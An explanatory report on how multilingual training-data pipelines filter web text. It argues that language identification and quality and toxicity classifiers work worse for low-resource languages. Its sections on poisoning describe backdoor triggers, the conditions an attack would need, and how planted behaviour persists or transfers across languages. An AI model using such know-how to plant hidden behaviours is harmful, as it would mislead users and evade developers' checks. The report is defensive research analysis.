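# Low-resource languages as a weak point in training-data filters

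## How multilingual training text is filtered, and what poison would have to do

Most of the text that large language models learn from comes from the public web. Developers first run it through a pipeline, a series of programs that strip the menus from pages, sort documents by language, drop duplicates and remove text that looks useless or offensive. Engineers tuned most of these programs on English and other widely written languages. The programs tend to work less well on other languages, and for many languages some of them do not exist.

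Anyone can publish on the web, including someone who wants to change how a future model behaves. Text planted in training data for that purpose is called *poison*. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, worry that attackers could use languages with few checking tools as a "springboard" to reach users of larger languages. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TUBA*, add that developers made most data filters for larger languages, so malicious text could enter through languages that get less scrutiny and then affect far more people. Poison may get in more easily through these languages, and its effects may cross into English, but either could be true without the other.

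A *low-resource language* here is one with little digital text and few labelled datasets or tools. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 papers on such languages and found limited agreement on what the term means. The most common criterion was a lack of data, usually labelled data, but some papers used the number of speakers, the available software or the language's place in schools and government. Speaker numbers are a poor guide, since millions of people speak Quechua, which researchers still count as low-resource. Without labelled examples, filter builders can't train a toxicity classifier in the usual way, and without much raw text, they struggle even to work out what normal text in the language looks like.

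### One page through the pipeline

Suppose a news site publishes an article in Swahili. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes how an open dataset of web text in over 1,000 languages was built, and we can follow the article through the same steps.

A crawler first has to find the article. If the site blocks crawlers, the article is not collected. Common Crawl, a foundation that publishes archives of the web, released 2.2 billion pages in its November 2026 archive alone. FineWeb2 draws on 96 such archives, from 2013 to April 2024. Common Crawl labels each document with up to three languages, using a detector that covers 160, but the FineWeb2 team relabelled everything.

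A blocklist of web addresses then removes adult sites, and an extraction program determines which parts of each page count as running text and pulls them out of the page's code. Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) used the same extractor for *HPLT 3.0*, a rival dataset in almost 200 languages, and tuned it to favour clean output over speed and completeness.

The next step is *language identification*, the automatic labelling of a text with the language it is written in. The usual tool is a small classifier that works from short runs of characters and returns a language and a confidence score. Penedo and colleagues judged heavier neural classifiers too slow and expensive at this scale. Each classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. One popular model has 176, while GlotLID, which FineWeb2 uses, has 1,880. When a language has no label, the pipeline either discards its text or files it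 under another language.

The confidence score matters too. Older datasets set one bar for every language: mC4 kept documents scoring above 70%, and CC-100 put the bar at 50%. Penedo and colleagues set a separate bar for each:

threshold = max{0.3, min{0.9, median(X) − σ(X)}}

Here X is the set of confidence scores for documents with a given label, and σ is their standard deviation. The threshold is one standard deviation below the median, but never under 0.3 or over 0.9. In an invented example, a median of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.10 give a threshold of 0.85. A median of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.30 would give 0.20, so the threshold is raised to the minimum of 0.30.

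In the team's tests, Arabic and Russian models did best with thresholds above 0.8, and Swahili models with a threshold around 0.3. At those settings, the filter would keep a Swahili article that scored 0.5 but remove a Russian article with the same score. Even the lower threshold removed almost 65% of the text labelled Swahili.

The program then removes duplicates within each language. It breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words, groups documents that share many of them, and keeps one per group. To do this it needs to know where words begin and end, which is hard to tell in Thai or Chinese, so the language label also determines which word splitter it uses. Where a language had no splitter, the team used one from its closest relative. Many pipelines deduplicate last, but the team did it early so that they could see the effect of each later filter.

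The filter then applies rules about how often words repeat, how long the average word is, and what share of lines end in punctuation. Sensible limits differ between languages (German words are long, Chinese ones short), so the team derived limits for each language from statistics on reference text such as its Wikipedia. The article must also contain at least two stopwords, very common words like "the" in English. The stopword lists came from word counts, but the source text for some languages, Wikipedia in particular, contained so much English that English words ended up on their lists, and the team had to fix them.

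Penedo and colleagues trained 207 small models on nine languages, including Swahili, to choose how to set the limits. They later checked the finished pipeline on five more. For the remaining languages, they set the limits with a formula that did well elsewhere, which is reasonable but untested there.

Low-resource languages did get one filter of their own. When such a language has a large close relative, text in the relative can fill much of its corpus, sometimes more than 90%. About a third of the language labels had a noticeable problem with this. For those, the team removed documents that contained no words distinctive of the language, with some exceptions based on the web address.

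Low-resource languages do get fewer trained classifiers. A *quality filter* keeps the documents judged most useful for training, using either rules like those above or a classifier. A *toxicity filter* removes hateful, sexual or violent text. Developers often add both kinds of classifier on top of a dataset like FineWeb2. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, lists toxicity classifiers for nine languages, not including Swahili, and a quality classifier for 20. Text in the remaining languages went into the training data as FineWeb2 supplied it. Oepen and colleagues instead scored every document on a scale meant to work for any language, though their genre labels cover only 104 languages.

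If the article survives all these steps, it enters a pool of text, and the way developers sample from that pool determines how often the model trains on it, and when. FineWeb2 includes repetition weights from one to ten, based on how many copies of a document the crawls contained and how documents with that many copies fared in the filters. Developers may also change the mixture during training, as the *Apertus* team did over five stages.

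The early language label therefore determines the word splitter, the comparison documents, the stopwords and the numerical limits, as well as whether any later classifier runs at all. If the language classifier mistakes the Swahili article for another language, every later program measures it against the wrong norms. The article may then be thrown out, which is partly what the stopword rule is for, or something that the right norms would have caught may get through.

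These steps screen for junk, duplicates and offensive text, not for poison, so they catch planted text only when it resembles one of those. NIST warns, without excepting English, that finding poisoned data in a large training corpus may be very difficult.

### Backdoors, and two ways in

Some poison changes a model's behaviour on all inputs. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained small models on planted text that favoured one company over a rival, and measured whether the models came to favour that company too. Other poison teaches a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a *trigger*, which can be a word, a phrase or a topic.

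Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, built a harmless backdoor that made their model switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. The standard measure of a backdoor is the *attack success rate*, the share of test inputs containing the trigger that produce the planted behaviour. The team also checked that the model stayed in English when the trigger was absent and when the prompt contained a similar-looking string. These checks matter because ordinary testing would soon expose a model that switched to German at random.

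The German output is not an example of *cross-lingual transfer*, in which something a model learned from data in one language appears in its output in another. Transfer would occur if, for example, poison in Swahili documents changed the model's answers to someone writing in English. Researchers measure transfer by poisoning the data in one language and computing the attack success rate in another language whose data they left clean.

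Poison can enter at two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns from enormous amounts of mostly web text, and poison has to get past the pipeline described above. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a much smaller, more carefully chosen collection, often instructions paired with good answers. That material may come from contractors, volunteers or other models, so an attacker needs access to the process that produces it and can't rely on publishing a web page. He et al. imagine an attacker who contributes to a collaborative annotation project. Souly et al. raise the possibility that attackers could infiltrate contractors, and note that researchers have studied the feasibility of this route less than that of poisoning the web.

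An experiment that places poison directly in fine-tuning data can show whether a backdoor transfers to other languages, but not whether a web filter would have stopped the poison, because the poison never went through one. Pretraining poison also has to survive all the fine-tuning that follows, while fine-tuning poison may be followed by little further training.

### The chain of conditions

Graf and colleagues break the entry of planted text into a corpus into stages and multiply the probabilities:

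P(included) = P(an outsider can add text to the page) × P(crawler and extractor capture it) × P(filters keep it)

Each factor assumes that the earlier ones went the attacker's way. The product covers entry only, and the team tested the effect on models separately. For poison in a low-resource language to reach English speakers, the chain has to be longer:

1. A crawler collects the planted text, and extraction preserves it.
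2. The text passes the filters that apply to its language label.
3. Enough of it reaches the training mix.
4. The model learns the behaviour.
5. The behaviour appears when people use the model in English.
6. The behaviour survives later training.

Weak filters directly affect only the second condition. Suppose that filters pass one planted document in twenty in English and every one in some small language. A planted document is then twenty times as likely to get through in the small language. But if the behaviour it teaches never shows up in English, the attack poses no risk to English speakers. An audit that finds a terrible filter has found a real defect, but has not yet shown that anyone can exploit it against users of another language.

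Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data, so developers cannot rely on volume to dilute the poison. In a small language, however, even a modest number could be a conspicuous share. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, but only 203 of them have at least 10,000 documents. In 70% of the combinations, more than half of the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites. A few hundred documents of another kind would stand out in such a corpus if someone who reads the language looked at it.

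The conditions may also conflict, because the scarcity of text that weakens filters could also make a model worse at the language and perhaps weaken the links it learns between that language and English. In that case, the languages that are easiest to poison would be poor choices for an attack on the model's behavior in English. This is conjecture, but it is a reason not to assume that the worst-filtered language is the most dangerous.

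Evidence is mixed on whether poison survives later training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, found that three of the four kinds of attack they planted in pretraining still had a measurable effect after the models became chatbots. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a backdoor can survive the clean training that turns a model into a software agent, and that it grew stronger with model size. But Souly and colleagues found that further clean pretraining slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor, and Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed more of the planted preference in larger models, the opposite of Hu's trend. Hu's and Graf's results may not conflict, because favouring a company and obeying a trigger are different things to learn. Both teams poisoned English-language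 corpora, so how well poison in a small language would last is a separate question.

Poisoned text can harm speakers of the language it is written in even if its effects don't transfer to other languages. If planted Swahili text changes a model's answers in Swahili, it affects the people who ask questions in Swahili, whatever the model does in English. The developer may also be slow to notice. Penedo and colleagues found that many languages lack evaluation tasks, and that many of the existing tasks are machine translations, some with English words left in the questions.

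## Audits and benchmarks of language identification

Audits and benchmarks show that language identification, on which the later filters depend, works much less well for rare languages on the open web than for English and a few dozen other large languages. In 2005 the computer scientist Paul McNamee called it a solved problem and recommended it as an exercise for undergraduates, and for the large languages he was roughly right.

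### From letters to a label

Many pipelines use fastText, an open-source text classifier, or an identifier built on it. In *GlotLID*, Kargaran, Imani and colleagues (2023) collected 289 million sentences in 1,832 languages and trained a fastText model on most of them.

The program cuts each word into every run of two to five characters that it contains. The Swahili word *habari* ("news") yields *ha*, *hab*, *haba*, *habar*, *ab*, *aba* and so on. Each run points to one of about a million entries in a table, and each entry holds a vector, a list of 256 numbers set during training. The program averages the vectors for the whole sentence into a single vector z. It then computes a probability for every language ℓ on its list:

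P(ℓ | sentence) = exp(w_ℓ · z) / Σ_k exp(w_k · z)

Here w_ℓ is a second vector, learned for language ℓ, and the sum runs over all the languages on the list. The most probable language becomes the label, and its probability is the confidence score that pipelines compare with a threshold.

The probabilities add up to one across the list, so a high score means that one label fits much better than the others, not that it fits well. Text in a language missing from the list can get a high score for that language's nearest relative. The table also has fewer entries than there are possible runs of characters, so a run that never occurred in training still points to an entry whose numbers reflect other text. The first GlotLID labelled some Cherokee sentences as Mandarin because its training data contained no text in the Cherokee script. Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze (2024), in *GlotCC*, reduced such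 errors in GlotLID's third version by adding 157 "undetermined" labels, trained on random strings from scripts that the data lacked, and further labels for garbled PDFs and other junk text from the web.

A higher threshold removes errors but also discards correctly labeled text. Researchers usually summarize this tradeoff with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision (the share of texts with a language's label that are in that language) and recall (the share of a language's texts that get its label). On sentences translated from Wikimedia articles, a threshold of 0.5 cut the false positive rate of the first version of GlotLID from 29 to 10 in 10,000, but also lowered its F1 from 95.7 to 92.4.

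### Identifiers trained on scripture

For many rare languages, the only sizeable labelled text is a Bible translation. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) note in *CommonLID* that identifiers covering more than a few hundred languages depend largely on religious text, such as a collection of Bibles in over 1,000 languages. A classifier trained on such text has to identify the language of football reports and product pages from letter patterns it learned from scripture.

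It is harder to say how much harm this does. GlotLID did well on Tetum, a language of Timor, in its developers' test, but failed to recognise a single sentence of the Tetum translation of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Kargaran and colleagues suspected that the different kind of text was the cause. For *ConLID*, Foroutan, Saydaliev and colleagues (2025) retrained a GlotLID-style classifier and tested it on 360 translations of the same declaration. The average F1 was 78 for the 95 languages with only Bible text in training, compared with 91 for the 330 languages with at least 10,000 training sentences, though the two groups overlap. Many Bible-only languages still scored well, so the team did not think Bible-only training fully explained the weak results. Languages with training text from several domains did best.

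The effect on corpora can be circular. In GlotCC, a web corpus that Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze built with GlotLID, religious websites supplied over 40% of the documents in languages with fewer than 100 documents. Those languages may have little else online, or the identifier may miss the rest. If it does miss ordinary modern prose, it also keeps poisoned text written in that style out of the corpus, so poor recall can hinder an attacker too.

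### The base-rate problem

False positives do more damage to rare-language corpora than poor recall does. Suppose a crawl holds 1 billion pages, of which 1,000 are in some rare language. An identifier with 95% recall finds 950 of them. With a false positive rate of only 1 in 10,000, it also mislabels about 100,000 pages in other languages as the rare one. The resulting corpus has about 100,950 pages, of which 0.94% are in the right language.

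In general,

precision = xr / (xr + (1 − x)f)

where x is the language's share of the crawl, r is recall and f is the false positive rate. When x is tiny, precision depends almost entirely on how f compares with x. In the example, the identifier would need a false positive rate of about one in a million for even half of the corpus to be correct.

Caswell, Breiner and colleagues gave this formula in *Language ID in the Wild* (2020) after meeting the problem at Google. They ran an identifier for 224 languages over about 100 billion documents. Its median F1 on held-out text was 96.8, yet for many of the rarer languages human reviewers judged only about 5% of the resulting text to be correct. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) uses an example from the same team, in which an identifier with a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, run over 100 billion documents, returns 10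 million false positives and 9,900 correct finds.

The misidentified text usually followed a pattern. Caswell and colleagues found that the Varhadi corpus was full of badly encoded PDFs. Half of the Oromo corpus was English because a common English word contains letter sequences that are also common in Oromo. Most of the "Uyghur" text was Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script. Their identifier had been trained on those two languages only in Cyrillic, so it labeled the Arabic-script text as Uyghur, the closest language on its list.

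The usual training method probably makes the problem worse. Developers train the classifier on a far larger share of rare-language text than the web contains, since otherwise it would hardly ever return a rare label. For GlotLID, Kargaran and colleagues sampled each language in proportion to its share of the data raised to the power 0.3. A language with 500 times as much text as another then appears only about 6.5 times as often. This helps the classifier find rare languages, but it also means the training data overstates how common they are.

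Reported false positive rates are lower for recent identifiers, at least on text like their training data. Foroutan and colleagues measured about 7 false positives per million for ConLID, their improved classifier. *What Language is This?* (Meister, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) reports about 18 per million for the corrected version of its classifier, UniLID. Both used held-out portions of the GlotLID collection. On the human rights declaration, the rates rose to over 200 per million. The table applies each rate to the example above, keeping recall at 95%.

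| Identifier and test text | False positives per million | Wrong pages added | Share of corpus correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 100 | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| ConLID, GlotLID collection | 6.7 | 6,700 | 12% |
| UniLID (corrected), GlotLID collection | 17.7 | 17,700 | 5% |
| GlotLID, six test sets combined | 60 | 60,000 | 1.6% |
| UniLID (corrected), human rights declaration | 203 | 203,000 | 0.5% |
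| ConLID, human rights declaration | 217 | 217,000 | 0.4% |

The rates were measured on different lists of languages, so the table can't be used to rank the identifiers. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues averaged the GlotLID figure over 1,351 languages. Most web text is in a few large languages, so the quality of the text labelled as a rare language depends on how often the identifier mistakes those languages for it. Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, has a larger relative, Tibetan, that can be mistaken for it. In a test with equal amounts of every language, 91% of the text that GlotLID labelled Dzongkha was Dzongkha. When Kargaran and colleagues multiplied the Tibetan text by 100 to imitate a web with one dominant related language, the share fell to 9%. Results may be much better than the table suggests for a language that doesn't resemble any large one. These figures describe the identifier's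 raw output, before pipelines apply thresholds and later filters to produce the finished corpus.

A poisoned English page is very unlikely to end up in the small corpus by accident. The 100,000 stray pages far outnumber the pages that belong there, but they are only one in 10,000 of the pages in other languages. A page that did end up there might escape the English filters, and because it is still in English, the model could learn from it without transferring anything between languages. The studies counted accidental errors and did not test whether someone could cause one on purpose.

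### What auditors found in real corpora

In the best-known audit, *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers who together could read about 70 languages. The volunteers examined 205 corpora, each covering one language or language pair, from five public datasets: mC4, OSCAR, CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix. For each corpus, one volunteer classified up to 100 randomly chosen lines as correct, in the wrong language or not language at all. Where nobody could read the language, volunteers used dictionaries and web searches.

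With every language weighted equally, 72% of lines in mC4 and 87% in OSCAR were correct. In mC4, 16% were in the wrong language and 11% were not language, while in OSCAR the shares were 6% and 7%. Weighting the languages by size raised the correct shares to 93% and 99%, because error rates were higher in the smaller corpora.

The other three datasets pair sentences with translations, so a bad translation also counted as an error. ParaCrawl was 76% correct, CCAligned 29% and WikiMatrix 24%. Nearly a third of the material in CCAligned was not language. Across all five datasets, 15 of the 205 samples contained no correct lines. Some mid-sized corpora were good and others were very poor.

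Kreutzer and colleagues picked the smallest corpora and languages their volunteers could read, so the equal-weight averages describe the weaker part of each dataset. They also told volunteers to be lenient, so the true quality may have been lower. The language identifiers behind these datasets have since been improved or replaced.

A more recent check, of GlotCC, gave a far better result. Kargaran and colleagues chose 653 of its language corpora at random and read up to 20 pages from each. On average, 93% of the pages were in the right language, and the median was 100%. But the team was checking its own work, mostly without native speakers. They identified each page's language from clues such as the web address, the language code in the page's source and the flag on the site. They left out any language they couldn't determine, and those may well have been the worst cases. Also, 566 of GlotCC's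 1,275 corpora contained fewer than ten documents.

The good score reflects the whole pipeline, not just the identifier. The team labelled each document as a whole and then line by line, and removed documents in which at least 60% of the lines disagreed with the overall label. They also dropped text that triggered most of their other quality warnings, such as placeholder text or endless repetition. This filtering probably explains how a corpus can be 93% correct when the base-rate calculation predicts a much lower figure.

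In *MC²*, a project on minority languages in China, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2023) checked all 654 websites behind the Uyghur part of CulturaX, a large multilingual dataset, and labelled the text by site. They found that 16% of it was Kazakh or Arabic. In the Uyghur part of OSCAR, the figure was 33%. Three years earlier, Caswell and colleagues, using a different identifier, had found large amounts of Kazakh in their Uyghur corpus, so the error is persistent and not specific to one program.

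The Uyghur result is consistent with GlotCC's average, since many of the 653 corpora could be bad even when the average is good. It shows that a good average is little help in judging the corpus for a particular language, especially one that shares its script with close relatives.

### CommonLID

An audit describes one finished dataset. To compare language identifiers, researchers need web text with human-checked labels, which was scarce until recently. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues built CommonLID to provide such text. Over 80 annotators, recruited mainly from among language-technology researchers, highlighted the parts of web pages written in languages they spoke. Anyone who annotated at least 100 documents could become a co-author of the paper. CommonLID has 373,230 lines in 109 language varieties, but only 78 varieties have more than 100 lines, and Nigerian Pidgin has two lines.

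Because volunteers were scarce, only 13% of the lines got labels from more than one person. Annotators disagreed on 3.2% of those lines. Over half of the disagreements concerned varieties of Arabic, whose boundaries are difficult for anyone to draw.

The team ran eight identifiers on CommonLID and five other test sets. The table compares CommonLID with FLORES+, a set of professionally translated sentences from Wikimedia articles. The first two scores are F1 averaged over the languages each identifier supports. The last column counts unsupported languages as zero.

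| Identifier | FLORES+ | CommonLID | CommonLID languages covered | CommonLID, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLD2 | 87.8 | 79.3 | 68 | 49.5 |
| fastText (NLLB version) | 92.2 | 72.6 | 74 | 49.3 |
| GlotLID | 96.5 | 68.6 | 96 | 60.4 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 | 68.0 | 76 | 47.4 |
| CLD3 | 71.5 | 66.2 | 55 | 34.3 |
| pyFranc | 80.4 | 61.3 | 70 | 39.3 |
| FUN-LangID | 86.2 | 57.8 | 86 | 46.4 |
| AfroLID | 67.9 | 43.5 | 23 | 9.2 |

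All eight identifiers did worse on web text than on clean sentences. GlotLID, the best on clean sentences, dropped by 28 points. CLD2, an old Google identifier trained on web pages, came first on the languages it covers, but it covers fewer languages, and they tend to be larger ones. GlotLID leads when languages an identifier doesn't cover count as failures.

Many of GlotLID's errors involve short lines full of names. It labelled an English list of football clubs as Banjar, a language of Borneo, and the English title of a Fauré piano quartet as Afrikaans. Such lines contain little evidence of their language, and they are common on web pages.

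Part of the drop may come from how CommonLID labels its data. It has one label for Arabic in general and others for Standard and Egyptian Arabic. When annotators used two such labels for a line, the team kept a copy under each, so an identifier that returns one label gets the other copy wrong. The two test sets also cover different languages, so the 28-point drop is a rough measure of how much harder web text is.

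Another feature of the design probably has the opposite effect, making recall look better than it is. Searching random web pages for languages as rare as Ligurian was impractical, so the team used existing identifiers to choose the documents. Text that none of those identifiers recognised never reached an annotator. The team also used an automatic tool to remove stray English lines, but had to switch it off for five languages, including Irish and Shona, because it mistook too many genuine lines for English.

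The large language models of 2025 did not solve the problem either. On a sample from all the test sets, OpenAI's GPT-5 came close to GlotLID for 76 widely covered languages, with an F1 of 91.8 against 93.5. On African languages, it scored 66.6 against GlotLID's 90.6. Newer models may do better, but their cost would still be a drawback.

For most of the languages on the longest lists, the accuracy of identification on web text is unknown. The version of GlotLID in this comparison has 1,868 languages. CommonLID tests 96 of them, and translations of the human rights declaration exist for 366. Bible translations cover 927, but for many of those languages the Bible is also the training data, so a high score there is weak evidence of accuracy on other kinds of text. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues conclude that a meaningful evaluation of the rarest languages is currently impossible, because no separate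 text exists to test on.

### What newer identifiers improve

ConLID and UniLID are both designed for languages with little training text. ConLID represents sentences as fastText does, but its training also pulls together the vectors of sentences in the same language and pushes apart those of sentences in different languages, in addition to rewarding correct labels. Comparing enough languages at once takes many examples, so Foroutan and colleagues kept the last 2,048 sentences in memory alongside each new batch of 128.

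The method raised the average F1 on the human rights declaration by 3.2 points for 30 low-resource languages, which the team defined as those with fewer than 10,000 training sentences. Languages with more training data gained 0.7 points. The 95 Bible-only languages gained 1.9 points, so the method reduces the problem of narrow training data but does not eliminate it.

The same team then compared ConLID's labels with GlotLID's on documents from FineWeb2, a leading dataset. The two identifiers agreed on about 90% of documents in high-resource languages but only 59% in low-resource languages. The team suggests that ConLID was probably right where they differed, since it had done better on the declaration. A gain of three points on a legal text in 30 languages is weak evidence for that. Without checked labels, the comparison shows only that at least one of the identifiers is wrong about a large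 part of the low-resource text in FineWeb2.

UniLID works differently. For each language, it stores how often every word fragment in a shared vocabulary occurs. To score a sentence as Swahili, the program splits the sentence into fragments in whichever way is most probable given the Swahili frequencies, then multiplies those frequencies together:

score_ℓ(sentence) = max over splits of φ_ℓ(v₁) × φ_ℓ(v₂) × … × φ_ℓ(v_M)

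Here φ_ℓ(v) is the frequency of fragment v in language ℓ. The program scores every other language the same way and returns the one with the highest score. A developer can add a language using only text in that language, without retraining the rest.

UniLID needs very little training data. Meister and colleagues tested it and fastText on Wikipedia text in 235 languages. Given five examples per language, UniLID labelled 69% of the test sentences correctly and fastText 10.5%. With 50 examples per language, UniLID reached 93%.

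The team's error analysis also helps explain why junk ends up in rare-language corpora. UniLID assigned about a third of its false positives to 1,084 languages that together made up under 4% of the test lines. Nearly all of these languages had little training text. In such cases, a language's estimated frequencies stay close to the even spread from which training starts, so strings from many other languages look moderately plausible in it. Meister and colleagues added a correction that re-examines predictions where such a language scored only slightly higher than the alternatives. Average F1 then rose from 60 to 78 for languages with fewer than 500 training examples.

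Most of this gain came on text from the same collection as the training data. On the human rights declaration, UniLID scored 85.6, fastText 85.5 and the corrected version 84.2. So differences between training and test text, which hurt the Bible-trained identifiers, remain a problem for the newest ones.

### Errors in the other direction

Language identifiers also mislabel text in smaller languages as a larger, related language, which is among the most frequent errors in web corpora. Czech and Slovak are so close that some sentences are correct in both. *CHALIS* (2026), a set of difficult test cases, gives the example "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem").

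"English" datasets also contain text in other languages. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) ran fastText over every line of five English corpora and part of a sixth. They estimated that each contained between 300,000 and 406 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of other languages. One of the six was C4, which had already been filtered by a classifier meant to remove all non-English text. Other languages made up only 0.22% of the training data for T5, a model trained on C4, and 0.78% of the data for RoBERTa.

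Since fastText makes mistakes, the two researchers read 200 of the flagged lines from each corpus. Most were entirely in another language, and some contained English next to its translation. But in a collection of stories, about a quarter of the flagged lines were entirely in English, often short pieces of dialogue in dialect.

Those small amounts seemed to matter. Blevins and Zettlemoyer tested the English models on labelling parts of speech in other languages, and RoBERTa did better in languages with more text in its training data (rank correlations of about 0.5 to 0.7). A language's similarity to English predicted performance less well. This is a correlation, and they did not test it by retraining a model on purely English text. Still, it suggests that a developer who tries to collect only English can't assume that text in other languages is absent, or too scarce for the model to learn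 from.

### Text with the right label

All of these studies measure how identifiers handle ordinary web text, and they leave little doubt that identifiers perform worse on rarer languages. They provide much less evidence about poisoned text. A perfect identifier would label a fluent Swahili page as Swahili and pass it on, even if the page contained a planted claim. Better recall would let through more of this text, along with more of everything else in the language. Researchers who poisoned translation data did run it through fastText, but none of the audits and benchmarks above included poisoned text.

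The audits could also rely partly on people who didn't speak the languages. Kreutzer and colleagues found that they could spot most of the defects, because a page of broken code or a corpus full of English is obvious to anyone. But someone who can't read Swahili can't spot a false statement in good Swahili this way. Detecting those statements is left to filters that assess a text's content, if the language has any.

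## Tests of quality and toxicity classifiers across languages

Since 2025, several teams have extended trained quality and toxicity classifiers to more languages, and the classifiers mostly worked where tested. But the teams tested few small languages, and none of the tests included poisoned data.

### Building a quality filter

Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, built a quality filter for 20 languages and used it to make FineWeb2-HQ, a selection of the best documents in FineWeb2. Their examples of good text were exam questions, chatbot conversations, and instructions paired with answers. Hardly any of these look like ordinary web pages, but the team expected web documents that resembled them to be well organised and informative. For each language, they took up to 80,000 good examples and an equal number of random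 FineWeb2 documents, assuming that most of the random ones were worse.

Next they needed to turn text into numbers. They used XLM-RoBERTa, an encoder trained on 100 languages, which converts the first 512 tokens of a document into an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings, even across languages, provided the encoder saw enough of both languages in training. A small neural network then learned to tell the good examples from the random documents:

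score(d) = σ(w · ReLU(W e(d) + b) + c)

Here e(d) is the embedding of document d, and W, b, w and c are numbers set during training. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. In the model card for the English version, *FineWeb HQ Classifiers*, a passage explaining bipolar disorder scores 0.93 and an advertisement for personalised wedding gifts scores 0.0001.

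The last step is to rank the documents in a language by score and keep the top share, called the *retention rate*, which is often 10%. Messmer and colleagues tested the method by training language models with 1 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on the filtered text in Chinese, German, French, Arabic and Danish. On a set of exam questions, models trained on the best filtered data matched the score of models trained on unfiltered data, with as little as 15% of the training text.

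### What goes wrong in small languages

In low-resource languages, the first thing to run short is examples of good text for training a quality classifier. The collections that Messmer and colleagues used cover between 14 and 101 languages, and the one with 101 consists of machine-generated text that nobody had checked for quality. In Arabic, 37% of its samples contained a placeholder for unknown characters, so the team removed them. The team covered only 20 languages, from Russian and Chinese down to Danish and Hungarian, because the best tenth of a small corpus is too little to train on.

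For *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025), Ali, Brack and colleagues had 15 people rate the educational value of 511 English web documents from 0 to 5, with three ratings per document. They then translated the documents into 35 European languages and checked whether their classifiers ranked the translations as people had ranked the originals. The classifiers did well in most languages but noticeably worse in Irish, Maltese and Basque. The team thought this was probably because the encoder that produced the embeddings had seen little text in those three languages.

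This is the only quality-filter test here that compares scores with human ratings, and it is fairly easy. The raters read the pages in English and the classifiers scored clean translations of them, so a classifier could pass and still misjudge what Irish speakers write on the web.

The third difficulty is choosing a cut-off. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues trained a classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and ran it on French. It separated good French text from bad almost perfectly, but the 90th percentile of its scores was only 0.027. Keeping the top 10% of documents would have given a sensible selection, whereas keeping only those that scored above 0.5 would have discarded nearly all the French.

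Developers use both kinds of rule. *DAiSy* (2026), a paper on choosing training data, applied the same cut-off of 3 out of 5 to FineWeb2 text in French, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and Chinese, and kept 1.56% of 2.37 billion documents.

If a filter uses the same score cut-off for every language, how much of a language's text it keeps depends partly on how high the classifier tends to score that language. Keeping a fixed share of each language, such as the top-scoring tenth, avoids this problem, but it keeps a tenth of a corpus even when nearly all of it is junk and discards nine tenths even when most of it is good.

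### Stretching quality filters to more languages

The simplest way to extend a quality classifier to other languages uses good examples in English only. In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell English instructions and popular explanatory answers from ordinary English web text. Because the classifier used multilingual embeddings, they could run it directly on French, German and Chinese. In French, keeping the top 10% of FineWeb2 raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's average on six reasoning benchmarks from 51.6% to 54.2%.

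The team measured success by benchmark scores. Most of the non-English benchmarks were translated from English, so they may favour training text that resembles English material. In the team's related experiment, models trained on good English text translated into Chinese did worse on a Chinese exam than models trained on good native Chinese text. A filter may therefore learn little from English examples about which local knowledge is worth keeping. The team's encoder covers over 50 languages, but their training runs needed more than 2 trillion tokens of raw text per language, which ruled out every small language.

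Turki and colleagues instead pooled examples from many languages to train one classifier. They used up to 100,000 good examples per language and repeated scarce ones up to three times. To test it, they trained 1-billion-parameter models on 103 billion tokens of filtered text in French, Spanish, Chinese or Arabic. The table gives average benchmark accuracy in percent.

| Language | Retention rate | One-language classifier | Pooled classifier |
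|---|---|---|---|
| French | 10% | 40.9 | 40.6 |
| French | 15% | – | 42.1 |
| Spanish | 10% | 37.5 | 38.6 |
| Chinese | 10% | 41.9 | 42.4 |
| Arabic | 56% | 37.1 | 37.6 |

The headline gain of 1.2 points in French compares a pooled classifier that kept 15% of the text with a French-only classifier that kept 10%. When both kept the same share, the pooled classifier scored slightly lower, so the gain combines the effects of pooling and of keeping more text. Changing the random seed used to sample the classifier's training data moved the average score by 0.8 points in French and 0.3 in Arabic. The team advises caution about the 0.5-point gain in Arabic, which is not much larger than the variation between seeds.

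Arabic also shows why developers tend to use looser filters on smaller corpora. When the team kept only 10% or 20% of the Arabic text and repeated it to fill the training run, the pooled classifier's average fell to about 37%. The Arabic corpus is not small, however, with nearly 58 million documents in FineWeb2.

More surprisingly, French models trained on data selected by the Nordic-language classifier averaged 41.5%, slightly above those trained on the French classifier's selection. This is encouraging for languages without examples of their own, but Turki and colleagues could not tell whether the classifier had learned something general about quality or only the formatting that the example collections share across languages.

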